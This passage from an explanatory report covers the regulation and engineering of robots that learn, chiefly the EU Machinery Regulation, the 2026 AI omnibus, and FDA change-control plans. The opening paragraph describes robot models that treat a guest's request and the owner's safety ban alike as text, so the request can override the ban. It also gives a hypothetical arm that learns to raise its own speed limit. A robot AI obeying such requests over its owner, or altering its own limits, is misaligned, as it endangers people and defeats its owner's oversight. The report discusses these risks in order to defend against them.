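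Writing the rule into the robot's instructions gives even weaker protection. Tsai and colleagues argue that models which turn images and text into movements do not generally separate safety rules from requests. If the owner forbids the robot to enter a room and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the model receives both as text. They propose separate inputs for tasks and safety rules, with an external check on who may change the rules. This is a research agenda, and they leave some questions open, including whether the separation would survive further training.

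For some hazards, an engineer can avoid having the robot interpret the scene by permitting only what is known to be safe. The robot could measure the pan's temperature and put down anything above 60°C only on the hob or on a marked metal stand. Enforcing this rule requires a thermometer and a list of places, and the robot doesn't need to recognise plastic. However, the robot will also refuse a stone worktop that would be safe, and somebody has to think of each hazard first. Tsai and colleagues recommend a similar default when the robot does interpret the scene. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the pitcher's handle, it should look from another angle or ask, and treat the connection as possible until it knows.

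Context can also affect the fallback controller. In one test that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds with a controller that did not account for the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that did account for it, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. In the extra 0.14 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 22 centimetres closer, so the robot has to begin the gentler stop earlier, which it can do only if it has already registered that the cup is full.

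## Legal limits on machines that change their own behaviour

A company can withdraw a promise about its robot unless the law makes that promise a condition of selling the robot. In Europe, the main law that sets such conditions is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive of 2006. Its rules do not use the word "robot", but as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, robots will regularly meet its definition of machinery, which covers linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part.

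The Regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, military machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's separate rules on electrical or radio equipment, so a home robot that learns to cook may be exempt if it counts as such an appliance.

### Task, movement space and the learning phase

The central provision for learning robots is section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some degree of autonomy, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Someone must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

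The same section limits adaptation as well as behaviour. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, even in the learning phase, if such changes could lead to a hazardous situation. It is unclear whether "generated" refers to the rules or the modifications. A second version of the duty, later in the section, has a comma after "rules", which suggests that it refers to the modifications. That reading is also more sensible, because it covers a robot that overwrites a speed limit set by a person.

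For example, suppose a manufacturer defines an arm's task as moving boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, within 1.3 metres of its base. The arm may learn a faster grip, but it must not learn to raise its own speed limit near people. If it learns to throw the boxes, the arm stays inside its movement space, but another line of section 1.2.1 requires that no piece held by the machine fall or fly off.

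The manufacturer defines the robot's task, and a broad definition, such as "handling goods", brings more hazards into the risk assessment than a narrow one. The assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. If a manufacturer advertises that an arm can learn to use new tools, it will find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen the arm using a knife.

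The Regulation also requires the machine to keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year, and a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload. With a new version every day, the log would hold about 1,800 versions at a time. Learning on board arguably involves no upload, but a separate provision still requires the robot to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software.

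### When the learned part is the safeguard

Machine learning subjects a machine to the strictest procedure only when it is used to protect people. Annex I, Part A lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, these are among only six categories that must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

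A safety function is a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A network that detects people and slows the arm performs a safety function, but a learned policy that packs boxes behind a light curtain does not, because the curtain provides the protection. The manufacturer can therefore avoid the compulsory assessment by keeping machine learning out of the safeguard, and the engineering evidence also favours this approach.

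The notified bodies have agreed to assess only the embedded system, not the whole machine (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets*, 2026). This saves work but can miss a dangerous interaction, such as the one between the braking robot's unchanged monitor and a policy that had learned to drive faster. The manufacturer remains responsible for the whole machine, but it may be the only one to check that combination.

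### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery. Mahler treats it as another name for self-learning and gives the example of a robot that avoids obstacles more efficiently as it gains experience. The wording of Annex I is the best argument for this reading. If everything produced by machine learning were self-evolving, the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The references to an intended evolution and to the machine's learning phase also make little sense for a network whose weights never change after sale.

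Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broad reading that includes networks trained in advance and then frozen. It says the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from machine learning itself, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network might fail to recognise a person who is crouching or carrying a large box, and no engineer could find the fault by reading its code. An independent check is useful whether the network is frozen or still learning. The Regulation's criteria give this reading some support, because they place a dangerous category in Part A if harmonised standards are lacking or if the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions can hold for a frozen network. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from the broad reading, but its argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

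The consequences depend on what the network does.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that packs boxes | General safety rules only | Must also keep to its defined task and movement space |
| Frozen network that detects people | Notified body needed unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Notified body always needed |
| Network that detects people and keeps learning | Notified body always needed | Notified body always needed |

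*Harmonised standards* are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to show compliance. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. While this is the case, the maker of a frozen person detector will probably need a notified body on either reading, so the middle row currently matters less than it might seem.

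The narrow reading leaves a loophole for fleet learning. If a manufacturer retrains a network on its own server every night and sends it to the robots, the robots have arguably not evolved by themselves, because the manufacturer made the change. A company could therefore escape the stricter rules by moving training from the robots to a server, even if nobody reviewed the results. The broad reading avoids this loophole, but it puts a network that has not changed for ten years in the same category as one that changes every minute.

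The narrow reading fits the wording better, but independent checks on safety components are meant to serve a purpose that favours the broad one. Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's experts endorsed the first chapters of their own guide on 5 November 2026, but those chapters explain only two points of section 1.2.1, on outside influences and software logs. The editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The experts' guide will not be legally binding, so the courts will have the final say.

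### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in many products. A robot maker would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. In July 2026 the EU removed most of this overlap with an omnibus, a single law that amends several others. The omnibus moves machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where only a few articles apply (Council of the European Union, 2026, preamble).

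The omnibus moves these requirements into machinery law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The omnibus does not change section 1.2.1 or the list in Annex I, so the limits on learning still take effect in January 2027.

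The Machinery Regulation takes effect more than eighteen months before the deadline for the new rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific regime in the interim. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that the existing safety requirements remain fully applicable, and that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Social Europe's complaint is fair for data quality and quality management, on which the Regulation has no detailed rules for AI. It is weaker for machines that learn at work, because section 1.2.1 already restricts them. But following a standard is voluntary, so the interim protection depends partly on what each manufacturer chooses.

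### Approving changes before they happen

A safety assessment normally covers one version of a product. If every update required a new assessment, a robot could not learn in service. The AI Act and US medical-device law both let a manufacturer obtain approval for a set of future changes along with the original product.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. For a system that keeps learning after sale, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must cover the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical means of keeping the system compliant with the Act.

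The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its version a *predetermined change control plan*. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

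Suppose that a surgical robot holds a patient's gallbladder aside while a surgeon operates. A neural network chooses how hard to pull, and a mechanical clutch slips at 5 newtons whatever the network commands. The manufacturer wants to retrain the network every three months on recordings from hospitals, so that the tissue slips out of the grip less often. For the FDA, it might specify the following:

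1. Only the network's weights will change. The clutch, the cameras, the type of operation and the group of patients will stay the same.
2. The manufacturer will keep some recordings out of training and use them for testing. Each new version must also complete 149 holds on realistic tissue models without a slip, which shows with 95% confidence that the slip rate in such tests is below 2%. Hospitals will return to the previous version if slips become more frequent.
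3. The main benefit is a steadier view for the surgeon. The main risk is that a network trained to avoid slips will pull harder and bruise the tissue, so the tests must also measure force.

Most of this plan would also serve as the description that the AI Act requires, and the two schemes would probably give the same result in obvious cases. The manufacturer could send hospitals a version that passes every test, but a version meant for a different operation would need a new review because its intended purpose would have changed. The manufacturer could not use this plan under either scheme to replace the clutch with one that slips at 8 newtons.

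The FDA's guidance gives manufacturers more detail than the AI Act does. It covers data, retraining, evaluation and the release of updates, including both updates that engineers install and those that happen automatically. The AI Act's exception for systems that continue to learn is a single sentence, supported by a short item in an annex. The exception removes only the need for a new assessment under the AI Act, so the robot must still pass the separate test for changes in European medical-device law.

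The omnibus seems to leave the exception available to surgical robots. According to Mondaq's *The Council And Parliament Agree To Slim Down And Delay Parts*, the political deal exempted machinery but gave medical devices only a mechanism for limiting overlaps. In the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that mechanism can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 43.

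Both schemes work best for occasional, separately tested versions, but the risk that an unsafe version will pass by luck still grows with each one tested. If 40 versions over ten years each had a true slip rate of 2%, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would pass by luck. A network that changed after every operation would need a different kind of plan, because nobody could run 149 test holds between patients. The manufacturer might instead certify a range for each weight, as SafeAdapt does, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as a description of a planned change.

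### The Machinery Regulation's own test for changes

Manufacturers of industrial robots can no longer rely on Article 43(4), because the omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act and left that article off the list of rules to copy. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the manufacturer has not "foreseen or planned", that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires alterations to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must reassess the machine.

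Under this test, a robot that learns can easily avoid being classed as substantially modified. If the manufacturer planned for the arm to become faster, the increase in speed is not a substantial modification. An unplanned increase counts only if it makes the existing guards inadequate in one of the specified ways. The definition seems to have been written for rebuilt machines, and it requires no test protocol for updates. The main constraint on planned learning is the original risk assessment, which has to cover the evolution that the manufacturer intends.

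### Aviation's preference for frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance only for models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats as separate problems the assurance of "learned" systems, which have stopped changing, and of "learning" systems, which change in operation. Neither document gives a manufacturer an established route to approval for a safety-critical model that learns in flight. A manufacturer can still improve its model by retraining it on the ground and seeking approval for the new version.

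The omnibus doesn't change this. It amends seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes rules on AI safety components. Those requirements do not include the exception for pre-determined changes, and existing aviation authorities keep their procedures. Modern aircraft use computers widely, so this caution is not a general distrust of software. A frozen model can at least be tested in the same form in which it will fly.

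### Which guarantees could serve as evidence

The rules rarely name a method of proof. The table matches the main requirements with technical guarantees that could support them.

| Requirement | Possible evidence | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the movement space | Mechanical stops, or a safe set with a run-time override | How large an error in the dynamics model the proof must tolerate |
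| Stay within the defined task | A shield, if the task has few enough states | How to define a task such as tidying a kitchen |
| No dangerous changes to settings or rules | A safety controller that the learner cannot alter, or certified ranges for the network's weights | How to show that a change could not lead to a hazard |
| Correction possible at all times | A safety-rated stop and a tested earlier version | How quickly the correction must work |
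| Appropriate and consistent accuracy (AI Act) | Confidence limits from trials, or PAC-Bayes bounds | The success rate, the confidence and the range of conditions |

The limit on movement space is the easiest to prove because position can be measured. A steel stop also fits the Regulation's order of priorities, which puts safe design first, protective devices second and warnings to users last. The limit on the task is much harder to prove. A robot that puts a hot pan on a plastic table is tidying the kitchen as instructed, and the notified body cannot use a barrier function to determine whether the robot has gone beyond its task.

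Humanoids cannot always stop in mid-stride, so it is difficult for them to meet the requirement that correction be possible at all times. The Regulation partly allows for such cases by requiring the manufacturer to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art makes impossible to meet fully. This is realistic, but it replaces an absolute limit with a dispute about what other manufacturers could have achieved.

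Statistical evidence also fits the wording imperfectly. Under Section 1.2.1, the control system "shall not" take the machine beyond its limits, but many guarantees for learning robots hold only with some probability. Such guarantees may still be acceptable, because the Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and even a safety-rated stop has a calculated failure rate. However, the Regulation doesn't specify how low a learned safeguard's probability of failure must be. A limit that holds with 95% probability at each state would clearly be too weak for an arm that could kill somebody, but it is unclear whether 99.9999% would be enough.

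The Machinery Regulation contains little on performance bounds because its purpose is to prevent harm. A delivery robot that loses the ability to deliver parcels can still comply. This may change by August 2028, because the Commission must carry over requirements from the AI Act, including one that systems maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lives. A manufacturer would then need evidence that updates do not worsen the robot's safety-related performance. Under the AI Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, and a notified body may have to judge it before any standard specifies a figure.
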